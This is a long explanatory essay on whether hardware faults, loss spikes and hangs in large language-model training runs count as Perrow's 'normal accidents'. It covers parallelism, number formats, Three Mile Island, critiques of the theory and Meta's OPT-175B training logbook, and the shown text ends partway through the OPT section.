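# Hardware faults, loss spikes and interruptions in large AI training runs: are they normal accidents?

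## How thousands of processors train one model, and how the training can fail

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on thousands of processors that work in step for weeks or months. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the failure of a single one may force a restart of the whole job. The question is whether such breakdowns are normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise when small failures combine in unforeseen ways, or just ordinary equipment failures that technicians fix by replacing the broken parts.

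Whether failures in a training run are normal accidents depends on how the run's parts rely on one another. A training run here means the whole effort to train one model, including all its stops and restarts.

### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them. The function takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the predictions fit real text. Meta's schedule for Llama 3 covered 1.2 million steps.

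In each training step, the program draws a batch of text and divides it among the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives a typical batch size of 4 to 60 million tokens. Each processor runs its share of the text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that text. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

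Since each processor saw different text, each now holds a different gradient. A collective operation combines them: a step in which all processors pool their results and none can go on until every one has contributed. The usual one is the all-reduce. As NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines it for a sum, each of k processors puts in a list of N numbers, and each gets back the same list, whose i-th entry is the sum of all the i-th entries. Dividing by k gives the average gradient. The optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model, then changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

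new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient.

Optimizers used in practice also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. This optimizer state takes more memory than the weights, and a run cannot resume properly without it.

### Splitting the work, and waiting for the slowest

The last paragraphs describe data parallelism, in which every processor holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. A large model doesn't fit on one processor. Hugging Face estimates that the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a 405-billion-parameter model take about 6,480 gigabytes of memory, while the kind of processor Meta used has 80. So engineers split the model as well as the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the individual tables of weights inside a layer, so that several processors compute one layer together. Pipeline parallelism gives each group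 of processors a few consecutive layers, and small portions of the batch (micro-batches) pass from group to group as on an assembly line, with some idle time while the line fills and empties.

Large runs use all of these together. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, lists Meta's arrangement, in which eight processors share each layer, sixteen such groups in a row make up one copy of the model, and 128 copies work side by side. The total is 16,384 processors.

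Each kind of split adds points where processors must wait for one another. Tensor parallelism is the most demanding. It needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, which describes the training of an open 176-billion-parameter model in 2022. BLOOM has 70 layers, so a single micro-batch needs 280 all-reduces across the two passes.

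Training of this kind is synchronous, meaning that the processors wait for one another's gradients before updating the model. This keeps the copies of the model identical, since a processor that went ahead with its own gradient alone would soon hold different weights from the rest. But it also means that a step can't finish until its slowest required participant does, and if one participant drops out, the step never finishes. The same problem occurs with far fewer than 16,384 processors. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 GPUs, where the failure of one meant restarting the entire job.

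### The terms in the engineers' logs

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the next gradient may be larger still. Meta raised the rate over the first 8,000 steps of Llama 3's training to a peak of 0.00008, then slowly lowered it to a hundredth of that.

Engineers also watch the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It can reveal a problem before the loss does. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, shows trial runs of an 80-billion-parameter model in which the norm went to infinity one step before the loss broke down, while the loss curve still looked flat. The loss then became NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for an undefined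 result such as infinity minus infinity. The standard precaution is gradient clipping. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit c, the program multiplies the whole gradient by c divided by the norm. This keeps the direction of the step and caps its length, but it cannot repair an infinite gradient.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and optimizer state from which training can resume. It also holds the run's place in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. Each BLOOM checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, including 329 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights. When a run stops unexpectedly, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint, so engineers have to weigh the time and storage that saving takes against the work they would have to repeat.

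Most of the arithmetic in training uses 16 bits per number instead of the 32 used in ordinary precision (FP32), so the choice of number format matters. A format divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range of sizes it can hold, and a fraction, which sets how finely it can distinguish nearby values. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7. *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) gives the range of FP16 as 2^-24 (about 0.00000006) to about 65,500, which is narrow. Multiplying 256 by 256 in FP16 overflows to infinity because the result, 65,536, is too large. Very small gradients become zero, and the weights they belong to stop updating. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but is coarser than FP16, with 128 steps between 1 and 2 compared with 1,024.

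Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradient, which scales the gradient by the same factor, then divides the factor out before the update. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer became zero without scaling, and recovering all of them took a factor of 2^28. A fixed factor that large could cause overflow elsewhere, so most programs adjust the factor during training. The dynamic version in *Full Parameter Fine-tuning for Large Language Models with Limited Resources* (2023) doubles the factor after a set number of passes without overflow; when an overflow occurs, it skips the update and halves the factor. A single halving is routine, but repeated halvings in a log mean that the gradients keep overflowing, which is often a sign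 that the run is in trouble. BF16 doesn't need loss scaling because it has a wider range.

### The physical chain

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA processors in 63 servers. Each processor computes gradients and holds them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits on the same package as the chip. The eight processors in a server exchange data over fast direct links called NVLink. Network cards, cables and switches carry data between servers, and a separate network connects them to the storage that holds text and checkpoints. All of this hardware needs power and cooling. It runs three layers of software. The drivers report many GPU faults as numbered codes, a communication library (usually NVIDIA's NCCL) carries out the collective operations, and the training code runs on top.

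A single collective operation needs the CPU, the GPU, the network card and the server's internal connections to work at the same time. *Mycroft* (2025) calls this "tight coupling", in the engineering sense. Meta's list of failed parts includes GPUs and their memory, cables, switches, power supplies and a server chassis.

Heat and electrical load can also affect training in ways that are easy to overlook. Meta's engineers found that throughput on Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because midday heat affected processor speed. The processors also share a power supply, and the engineers found that the data centre's power draw could swing by tens of megawatts when all the processors paused together for a checkpoint or a collective operation. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy load may also expose weaknesses that factory tests missed.

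The training code can also change during a run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe months-long runs at the company behind TikTok in which engineers keep updating the code to make it faster or to adjust the training. If a run fails just after such a change, it is hard to tell whether the new code or the hardware caused the failure.

### Four ways to fail

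A fail-stop fault halts a component, which makes the fault easy to notice. For example, if one GPU's memory develops an uncorrectable error, the driver logs a code, the program on that GPU exits, and the other 16,383 processors wait at the next collective operation until the job shuts down. Engineers replace the server and restart from the last checkpoint. They lose time, but what happened is fairly clear.

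A straggler still works, but so slowly that it delays all the others. Suppose dust clogs a fan, and one GPU overheats and drops to two thirds of its normal speed. Each training step now takes about nine seconds instead of six. No error appears, and the healthy processors spend the extra time inside collective operations, so the problem looks like a slow network. Meta's engineers say stragglers often appeared to them this way. Lablup's operators had no record of the speed of each step and noticed slow servers only by comparing one session with another.

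Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error signal. Suppose four processors compute gradients of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for some weight, which average 0.2. If a defective circuit turns the 0.3 into 8.3, all four processors receive the same wrong average, 2.2, and the faulty processor can't be identified from that value. The optimizer applies the wrong average, and the next checkpoint stores the damaged weights. As Wang points out, a checksum on the checkpoint file can't catch this error, because it can confirm only that the numbers haven't changed since they reached storage, not that they were right when they arrived.

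A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss, from which the run may or may not recover. For example, a batch might contain thousands of pages of repeated punctuation and arrive while the learning rate is near its peak. The resulting gradient is enormous, so the weights change sharply and the loss jumps from 2.1 to 5. The loss may fall back over the next few hundred steps. If it stays high until somebody intervenes, the spike has become a divergence, and engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batch. Every machine in this example worked correctly, but corrupted arithmetic can produce much the same curve, so engineers can't identify the cause of a spike from its shape alone. Among ByteDance's largest jobs in one month, Wan and colleagues traced three cases of NaN values to infrastructure and one to the engineers' own code, which is too few to show which cause is more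 common.

### One timeout, many causes

The same ambiguity is worse when a run stops making progress. PyTorch, the software framework used for much of this training, has a watchdog that raises an error and interrupts the job if a collective operation doesn't finish within a time limit, ten minutes by default. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a post that draws on Meta's experience, calls this a "catch-all" error because anything that keeps one processor from joining the operation will trigger it.

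A broken link between two GPUs can make a training run hang, because it may stall without returning a clear error code. An extreme straggler, such as a server that takes more than ten minutes to load its data, can also cause a hang, as can a programming mistake that makes one processor call a different operation from the others. Silent corruption could plausibly cause one too, if a wrong value sent one processor's program down a different branch and made it skip an operation the others were waiting for.

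Reports differ on how often each cause is responsible. At Meta, over 60 percent of the timeouts began on the ordinary processors that schedule work for the GPUs, for instance in slow data loading or in programs that had fallen out of sync, and 20 to 30 percent came from the network or other hardware. Those shares cover four training frameworks, only one of them for language models. In ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues counted 26 hangs in a month, of which 21 came from infrastructure and 5 from user code. Their "infrastructure" category includes some software, and 26 cases is a small sample, so the two counts do not clearly contradict each other. Still, an engineer who sees only the timeout could not safely assume either kind of cause.

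The error also doesn't show where the fault is. According to PyTorch, the processor that reports first is rarely the one at fault, and is usually a healthy one that has waited longest. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) describes how one stalled GPU blocks its peers, which then block theirs, so the message can come from a machine several hops away. Splitting a model in different ways makes the fault harder to find, because each GPU belongs to several groups at once. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), written by engineers with experience of very large runs, reports that a failure in one group often spreads to others. In one of its cases, the timeout identified neither the operation nor the machine responsible. Even experts can spend hours on a single timeout, according to the summary of a Meta talk at @Scale, an engineering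 conference.

A run can also restart without a diagnosis. On 23 May 2026, a job on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer completed step 37 and then went silent, with no error message from any machine. A watchdog killed it after thirty minutes. The recovery script replaced a server without any evidence of which one was at fault, then restarted the job. Foreman reports that the job then reached step 296, when its allotted time ran out.

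## What Charles Perrow meant by a normal accident

Engineers who restart a run without knowing what stopped it are in a position Perrow studied in other industries. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He first set it out in an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), then extended it to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999).

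### Three Mile Island

The reactor's primary cooling circuit carried heat out of the core in water under high pressure. Water in the secondary circuit absorbed that heat, turned to steam and drove the turbine. On 28 March 1979 two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started but could not deliver water, because workers had closed the valves in front of them during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve was shut.

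*Book Review*, a long summary of Perrow's 1984 edition for a course at Ohio University, counts four failures in this sequence, all within the first thirteen seconds. Water escaped through the stuck valve for 140 minutes, until a third of the coolant was gone. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, but they could see pressure rising in a tank called the pressurizer. They had learned never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water supply. This made the accident worse, and more than half of the core melted.

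Perrow returned to the case in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry. He writes that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could easily have dealt with any of them alone but could not handle the combination. He therefore cared little about which fault came first, since a plant of that size always has a few faults, and asked what kind of system allows small faults to combine.

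### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow's answer has two parts, and the first concerns how a system's components affect each other. Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of work, or if people can at least see and understand it. A crane operator doesn't plan for the hook to break above a boiler, but he knows what will happen next if it does. Complex interactions are unplanned or unfamiliar, and the people in charge either can't see them or can't make sense of them at the time.

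One of Perrow's examples is an oil tanker that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The crew felt only a slight jar. Oil seeped from the torn tank into the pump room next to it, then past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo tank and the engine had no working connection, but they were close enough together for oil leaking from the tank to reach the engine room.

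This kind of complexity has little to do with size or advanced technology. Perrow calls universities complex and the manufacture of fighter planes linear. Complexity is also a matter of degree, because most interactions in any system are linear. In *Book Review*'s rough illustration, a system prone to these accidents might have 90 percent linear interactions, while a safer one has 99 percent.

The other part is coupling, or how little slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, work can't wait, the steps have to come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Spare supplies and people are scarce. Any buffer or substitute has to be designed in, because there is no time to improvise one. A loosely coupled system gives people room to delay, reorder or substitute. For example, if a teacher falls ill, a university can find another or move the class.

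Perrow put the two properties on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight.

| | Mostly linear | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow expects normal accidents in the upper right of his chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands what is happening. A dam is just as tightly coupled, and its failure may kill thousands, but engineers can understand how it failed. Universities produce many surprises, but they are loosely coupled, so people have time to respond.

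### What "normal" means

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system. He thought they were rare, and he wrote that the term was "not a statement of frequency". He compared them to death, which is normal for us although each of us dies only once.

Perrow also distinguished accidents from incidents, using four levels of a system. The lowest is a part, such as a valve. Parts that work together form a unit, such as a steam generator. Units form a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling circuit, and the subsystems together form the system, in this case the plant. Perrow calls an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or a unit, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole system.

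Perrow divides accidents by how they come about. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow an anticipated sequence. A system accident, also called a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with the failure of a part, so an investigator can't identify the kind of accident from the first fault in a log.

Perrow estimated that few of the events reported at American nuclear plants were system accidents. Operators filed about 3,000 event reports a year. He judged that 90 percent described incidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the remaining 300 were system accidents, which is 15 to 30 a year, or at most one report in a hundred. If training runs were at all similar, a log with several hundred interruptions might contain one or two normal accidents, or none. A high count of failures is therefore weak evidence for or against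 normal accidents, and each case has to be judged by what failed and how.

### Four tests

Perrow never reduced his definition to a checklist. The following four tests are a summary of it, made for the purpose of judging training failures:

1. The damage went beyond a single unit.
2. More than one thing failed.
3. The failures interacted in a way that the designers and trained operators had not anticipated.
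4. For some period, the operators did not understand what was happening.

The fourth test is the least strict. Perrow wrote that normal accidents in complex industrial systems are generally, though not always, incomprehensible for a time, so an event that passes the first three tests but fails this one can still be a candidate. Being hard to understand is not enough to make an event a normal accident. If a run hangs because of one broken cable that engineers take a day to find, it doesn't qualify, because only one thing failed.

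Perrow uses "failure" broadly, to cover faults in design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. In a training run, that would include a programming error, a badly chosen setting, a corrupted batch of text, an overheated room or a dead GPU.

The first test requires deciding what the system is, and Perrow's levels don't settle this. Peter Ladkin, who classifies aviation accidents that involve computers, points out that the same event may count as a component failure or an interaction failure, depending on how the analyst divides the system. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on the theory, adds that even the interface between two parts can reasonably count as a part. If two GPUs each work but can't communicate, an analyst who lists the link between them as a part will find one failed component, while an analyst who lists only the GPUs will find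 a puzzling interaction between two working components.

One workable way to divide a training run is to treat a GPU, memory module or cable as a part, a server as a unit, and the network, storage, power and cooling, and training software as subsystems. The system is the run itself and the weights it has produced so far.

On that division, every crash stops the system's output, but not every crash is an accident, because, as *Book Review* notes, an incident may also force the whole system to shut down. An accident requires damage at the higher levels. If one GPU dies, the run stops, and engineers replace the server and resume from a sound checkpoint, then nothing above the level of a unit has suffered damage. The lost hours of work could fairly be counted as damage to the run, since Perrow's definition of an accident also mentions the functioning of the system. That reading changes little,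 because a lone dead GPU would then pass the first test but still fail the second.

Other choices of system move the line between incident and accident further. If the system is the data centre, which may have other jobs to run, the crash of one job is usually an incident. If the system is the finished model, a crash may leave no trace in it, while a silent error that spoils the weights would damage it even though the run never stopped. The run is the most useful choice for reading engineers' logs, because the engineers were trying to keep it going, but a verdict that depends on this choice deserves less trust than one that stays the same when the system is defined differently.

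### Objections to the theory

Andrew Hopkins, a safety researcher and one of the theory's sharpest critics, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. His later paper *Issues in safety science* still lists it among the field's widely cited but problematic theories.

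Perrow largely concedes that his theory covers few accidents. In his encyclopedia entry, he says that none of the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters was truly a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. The theory would then be a poor guide to disasters in general, but it may still be right about the few cases it covers.

The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Perrow placed each industry on his chart by his own judgement, and the axes have no units. He could cite a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and, by his account, supported the theory. That helps with refineries, but anyone who places a training run on the chart still has to argue from the run's features, and a reasonable person could put it somewhere else.

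Hopkins also questions Perrow's central example, Three Mile Island. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) contrasts Perrow's view that technology makes some major accidents inevitable with a rival explanation. Perrow's own article includes much evidence that supports doubts about his view. The relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. Eighteen months before the accident, operators at a plant in Ohio had faced nearly the same sequence and had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then wrote a memo asking it to warn other plants. Another engineer had described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the regulator in 1977. These two engineers' warnings cast doubt on the claim that nobody had anticipated the accident.

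Perrow answers that these warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year, and no one had a reasonable way of sorting them. The manufacturer had held back the memo because some of its experts feared that the advice was dangerous. Their fear had some basis, since the new instructions the company finally issued caused trouble at another plant within months, and the company moved back towards the old ones. This is a good reply to the charge that managers ignored an obvious danger. But it doesn't fully justify the word "unanticipated", because someone had anticipated the interaction and the knowledge had not reached the control room.

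For training runs, it seems best to ask what the designers and engineers of that particular run could have been expected to know. The result of the third test then depends on when the run took place. Once one team publishes an account of a strange failure, the next team to encounter it can less easily say it was unexpected.

Engineers have made a different criticism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, but reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he reached it because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. They would rather design systems that people can control, by removing hazards, simplifying the design, loosening the coupling, adding monitoring, or fitting interlocks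 that block dangerous actions. Engineers do not need to foresee every cause of an accident. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, although nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that compares the two positions, finds that Leveson deals with the same features as Perrow but is more confident about managing them.

Perrow may disagree with Dulac and colleagues less than it seems. He recommended redesigning risky systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and he cited air traffic control as a success. Dulac and colleagues admit that tight, complex designs persist because they are often more efficient. So the disagreement is partly about how much efficiency to give up for safety. A company might make training safer by loosening the coupling, but it might not accept a slower run.

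Dulac and colleagues also accuse researchers who study organizations with unusually good safety records of confusing reliability with safety. They don't accuse Perrow of this, but the distinction matters for his definition because it requires failures, and they point out that components can cause an accident while each works as intended. A loss spike could be an example, if a batch of junk text arrives when the learning rate is near its peak and every machine is working correctly.

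Perrow's list of failures is broad, and it would be more disciplined to count only what the engineers would have corrected had they noticed it beforehand. Without that limit, one could get round the problem by calling the batch a failure of supplies and the learning rate a failure of design, but then almost anything would become a failure once the outcome was bad. The closed valves and the stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island easily qualify under this rule. So does a batch full of junk text, but a learning rate that was following its planned schedule usually doesn't, so a spike caused by those two together would involve only one failure. The drawback is that Perrow's tests will then exclude some accidents that Leveson would recognize.

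Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that the inevitability of normal accidents may not matter in practice, because the expected wait for one could be far longer than the life of the system. A nuclear plant runs for decades, but a training run lasts weeks or months, so most runs could finish without a normal accident even if they are prone to them.

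### Perrow's chart and AI

Scholars have applied the theory to AI, mainly to systems in use. Maas did so in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents" which, judging by its title, concerns the governance of AI deployment. Williams and Yampolskiy combine Perrow's ideas with other accounts of organizations and with AI safety research in a framework for assessing AI applications. They argue that giving AI components a broader role makes the surrounding system harder to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely.

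One historical example is closer to training. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that adjusted their own settings as they ran. Some worked smoothly for a long time, broke into violent oscillation, and then settled down again. During the calm periods, the incoming signal varied too little for the controller to estimate its settings properly, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing variety, which let the controller correct its settings. This looks a lot like a loss spike that recovers without help, although the resemblance doesn't show that the cause is similar.

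Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, place AI on Perrow's chart. They consider current systems complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products feed one model's output into another, and they expect future systems to move closer to nuclear plants on it. They cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as evidence of complexity, but a large number of components is weak evidence by Perrow's standard. Their stronger argument is that engineers could check each stage of older translation programs, whereas a single network now does everything and has no separate stages to check. They also add two properties to Perrow's pair, namely that AI is easy to obtain and that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

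Their case studies are voice assistants and self-driving cars. They mention training only briefly, noting that some developers use one model's output as the reward for training another. This is coupling between models, and they don't discuss how the processors, networks and software inside a single run affect one another.

### Where a training run belongs on the chart

Perrow's chart doesn't include training runs, so any placement of them is an interpretation. But his lists of traits make it possible to start from a run's design before looking at what has gone wrong in practice.

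Several features of a large training run suggest complexity. Perrow warns about common-mode connections, where one component serves several others and can disturb them all at once. The servers in a run share a network, storage, power and cooling, and each GPU belongs to several communication groups, so a single fault may show up in many places. Some subsystems also affect each other in unintended ways, as with the power swings and midday slowdowns that Meta's engineers found.

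The learning process adds further complexity. Each update changes the weights that produce the next gradient, creating a feedback loop. The controls on this loop (the learning rate, the clipping limit and the loss-scaling factor) affect one another, and engineers monitor training through indirect measures such as the loss. Perrow thought that processes which transform their materials, as chemical plants do, were especially vulnerable because people often know what works without knowing why. Training resembles these processes more than it resembles an assembly line.

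The hardware, by contrast, is uniform. Thousands of identical GPUs repeat the same planned sequence more than a million times, and one server can replace another. Perrow lists such easy substitution among the traits of linear systems. Many hardware faults also produce a numbered code. Since he didn't equate complexity with the number of parts, having 16,384 processors instead of 480 doesn't in itself make a run more complex in his sense, although it gives faults more chances to coincide. The hardware looks mostly linear, with some risky shared connections, and the learning process looks considerably more complex.

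Coupling is harder to judge because it depends on the timescale. Within a training step, it is about as tight as it could be, because the processors work in lockstep and engineers can't improvise a substitute in the few seconds a step takes.

Training runs have much more slack over hours or days. Engineers can halt a run, study the logs overnight, change the learning rate, skip some data, and resume from a checkpoint. They lose time and money while the processors stand idle, but the saved weights don't deteriorate. A nuclear core, by contrast, keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its operators can't simply stop and think. However, checkpoints and spare servers are buffers that somebody had to design in advance, which Perrow associates with tight coupling.

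A training run as a whole therefore belongs somewhat toward the complex side of Perrow's chart and near the middle for coupling, well short of the nuclear plant. This placement assumes that someone knows there is a reason to stop the run. Silent data corruption can reach every copy of the model without alerting anyone, and then the engineers don't know to use the slack they have.

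## Engineers' own accounts: OPT-175B, BLOOM and later runs

Meta's training of OPT-175B, between November 2021 and January 2022, left an unusually open record of engineers using that slack. OPT-175B is a language model with 175 billion parameters, which Meta built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3 and to share with researchers. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) covers the breakdowns in about a page, and Meta also released its engineers' 114-page logbook. According to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, this was apparently the first time a large language model team had published such a log. The account below relies mainly on the paper and the team's talks, and its few lines from the logbook are quoted second-hand. Newer processors and number formats have since replaced the ones Meta used, so OPT is best read as a historical case.

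### Ten attempts that went nowhere

Meta gave the project five engineers, about 1,000 processors and three months. The engineers calculated that 33 days of uninterrupted training would be enough, which left them about two months to choose and test their settings. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from other work in their lab, moved towards those published for GPT-3, and often went back to settings they had just abandoned.

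The team could not have learned much from some of these attempts, because the code for tensor parallelism had a bug. They noticed it on the third attempt and fixed it by the sixth. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes that uses OPT as its main example, counts some of the early tuning as wasted for this reason. It recommends testing training code as carefully as any other software, since a job that takes weeks is expensive to repeat.

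The training text was also faulty because it contained extra escape characters, such as backslashes. The model lowered its loss by learning to predict them, which taught it little about language. Trial runs on a smaller model exposed serious problems with the data before the month-long training began.

### Restarting by hand

The twelfth attempt, which produced the final model, began in mid-November on 992 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The team numbered its restarts, so 12.05 is the fifth restart of the twelfth attempt. The early restarts mostly had mundane causes. Of the first seventeen, six followed an error from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Two came after a GPU disappeared from the system, two after the job hung, one after an error from the communication library, and one after training slowed down.

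Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers removed more than 100 hosts (servers) from the job. If each host held the usual eight processors, the run used 124 hosts at a time, so the team removed nearly as many as it was using.

Zhang and colleagues describe a manual restart in four steps:

1. The engineers paused the run.
2. They ran a series of diagnostic tests on the machines.
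3. They cordoned off any host that the tests flagged, so that the job could no longer use it.
4. They resumed training from the last saved checkpoint.

This procedure is designed to find bad machines, a narrower aim than finding out what went wrong. A machine with an intermittent fault could pass the tests and fail again a day later. The lines quoted from the logbook read like maintenance notes: "We need to swap out 68" and "Node failure at ~1950 steps".

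The team also estimated that hardware failures had caused 70 or more automatic restarts. The engineers got this figure by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of hosts removed, which assumes that each restart removed one host. One logbook entry records the replacement of two nodes together, and if that was common, the estimate is too high. But an automatic restart after a passing fault might have removed no host, and the subtraction would miss it. The estimate is still good enough to show that hardware stopped the job more than once a day on average.

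*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites Meta's records for a count of over 40 interruptions in two weeks, while the OPT-175B paper's figures imply about 25 every two weeks on average. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the survey counts infrastructure and other external causes as well as hardware, and the two weeks may have been unusually bad.

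The engineers could stop the run to think, but doing so was expensive. A logbook entry reads, "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged". At that rate, an eight-hour overnight halt to study the evidence would cost $20,000. The run had slack in Perrow's sense, since a pause would not affect the weights, but the engineers were under pressure not to use it.

The worst single hardware event was a mistake by the cloud provider, if a second-hand quotation is accurate. In a discussion that the user nharada started on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, another reader quotes a logbook entry in which the team wrote that the provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster". The provider had been trying to replenish the team's spare machines, so the accident came from work on a safety measure. Perrow expected redundancy to have this kind of side effect.

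### When the loss diverged

After a hardware failure, the engineers could usually trust the last checkpoint. A divergence was harder to undo, because the problem might have started before that checkpoint was saved.

OPT kept its weights in FP16, which has a narrow range, and relied on dynamic loss scaling. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the loss-scaling factor crashed to 0 and the norm of the final layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) spiked.

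These could be connected through the arithmetic of FP16. Loss scaling can shift the gradients up or down within the format's range, but it can't widen the range. If the activations grow, some gradients are likely to grow with them and overflow, which lowers the scaling factor. A factor below 1 means that some gradients overflowed even without being magnified, so the program is now shrinking all of them to make the largest fit, and the smallest become zero. With a factor of 1/1024, this happens to gradients below about 0.00006, a threshold about a thousand times higher than without scaling. The program also skips an update after each overflow, so all 992 processors can be working while the model learns little or nothing.

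The paper claims only a correlation. When the engineers reset the factor by hand, the run recovered from some divergences but not all, which suggests that the factor's collapse was sometimes a symptom of a deeper problem.

The OPT team had foreseen overflow and built two defences against it, yet the run still had problems with its number range. When a program averages the gradients of N processors, their sum can overflow even if the average is small. For example, 1,000 gradients of 100 add up to 100,000, which FP16 can't hold. OPT's program therefore divided by the square root of N before adding and again afterwards, which in this example keeps the sum near 3,160.

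When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with a lower learning rate. For a restart point to be good, the loss-scaling factor had to be at least 1, and the activation norms had to fall afterwards instead of growing without limit. The engineers could not check the second condition from the saved file alone, because it depends on what happens after the checkpoint.

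The team originally planned to raise the learning rate to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily to a tenth of that. The actual schedule was much more irregular. Starting at restart 12.42, the team cut the rate from 0.00009 to 0.00006, the value used for GPT-3, then to 0.000054 and 0.00004. At restart 12.51 they raised it to 0.00006 again, soon lowered it to 0.000045, and had reduced it to 0.00003 by restart 12.53. These changes clearly affected how well the model predicted text held back from training.

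Early in the run, the engineers also lowered the limit for gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3, which they found helped stability. A gradient with a norm of 3 now shrank to a tenth of its length instead of a third. In the middle of the run, they moved to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, which reduced the growth of the activations and made training faster.

### The switch that was not a switch

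One of the attempted cures failed in an instructive way. OPT used the optimizer AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam's rule for each weight is roughly

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam therefore takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large. The engineers wondered whether plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which drops both averages and uses only the current gradient, would be more stable.

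They tried to make Adam imitate SGD instead of installing a new optimizer mid-run. They set ε to 100, which is so large that v hardly matters and every step is divided by about 100, and multiplied the learning rate by 100 to compensate. They also meant to switch off the averaging in m by setting the parameter that controls it to zero. After six restarts, 12.35 to 12.40, they discovered that this parameter had never been zero, so they had not been testing SGD and the results were useless.

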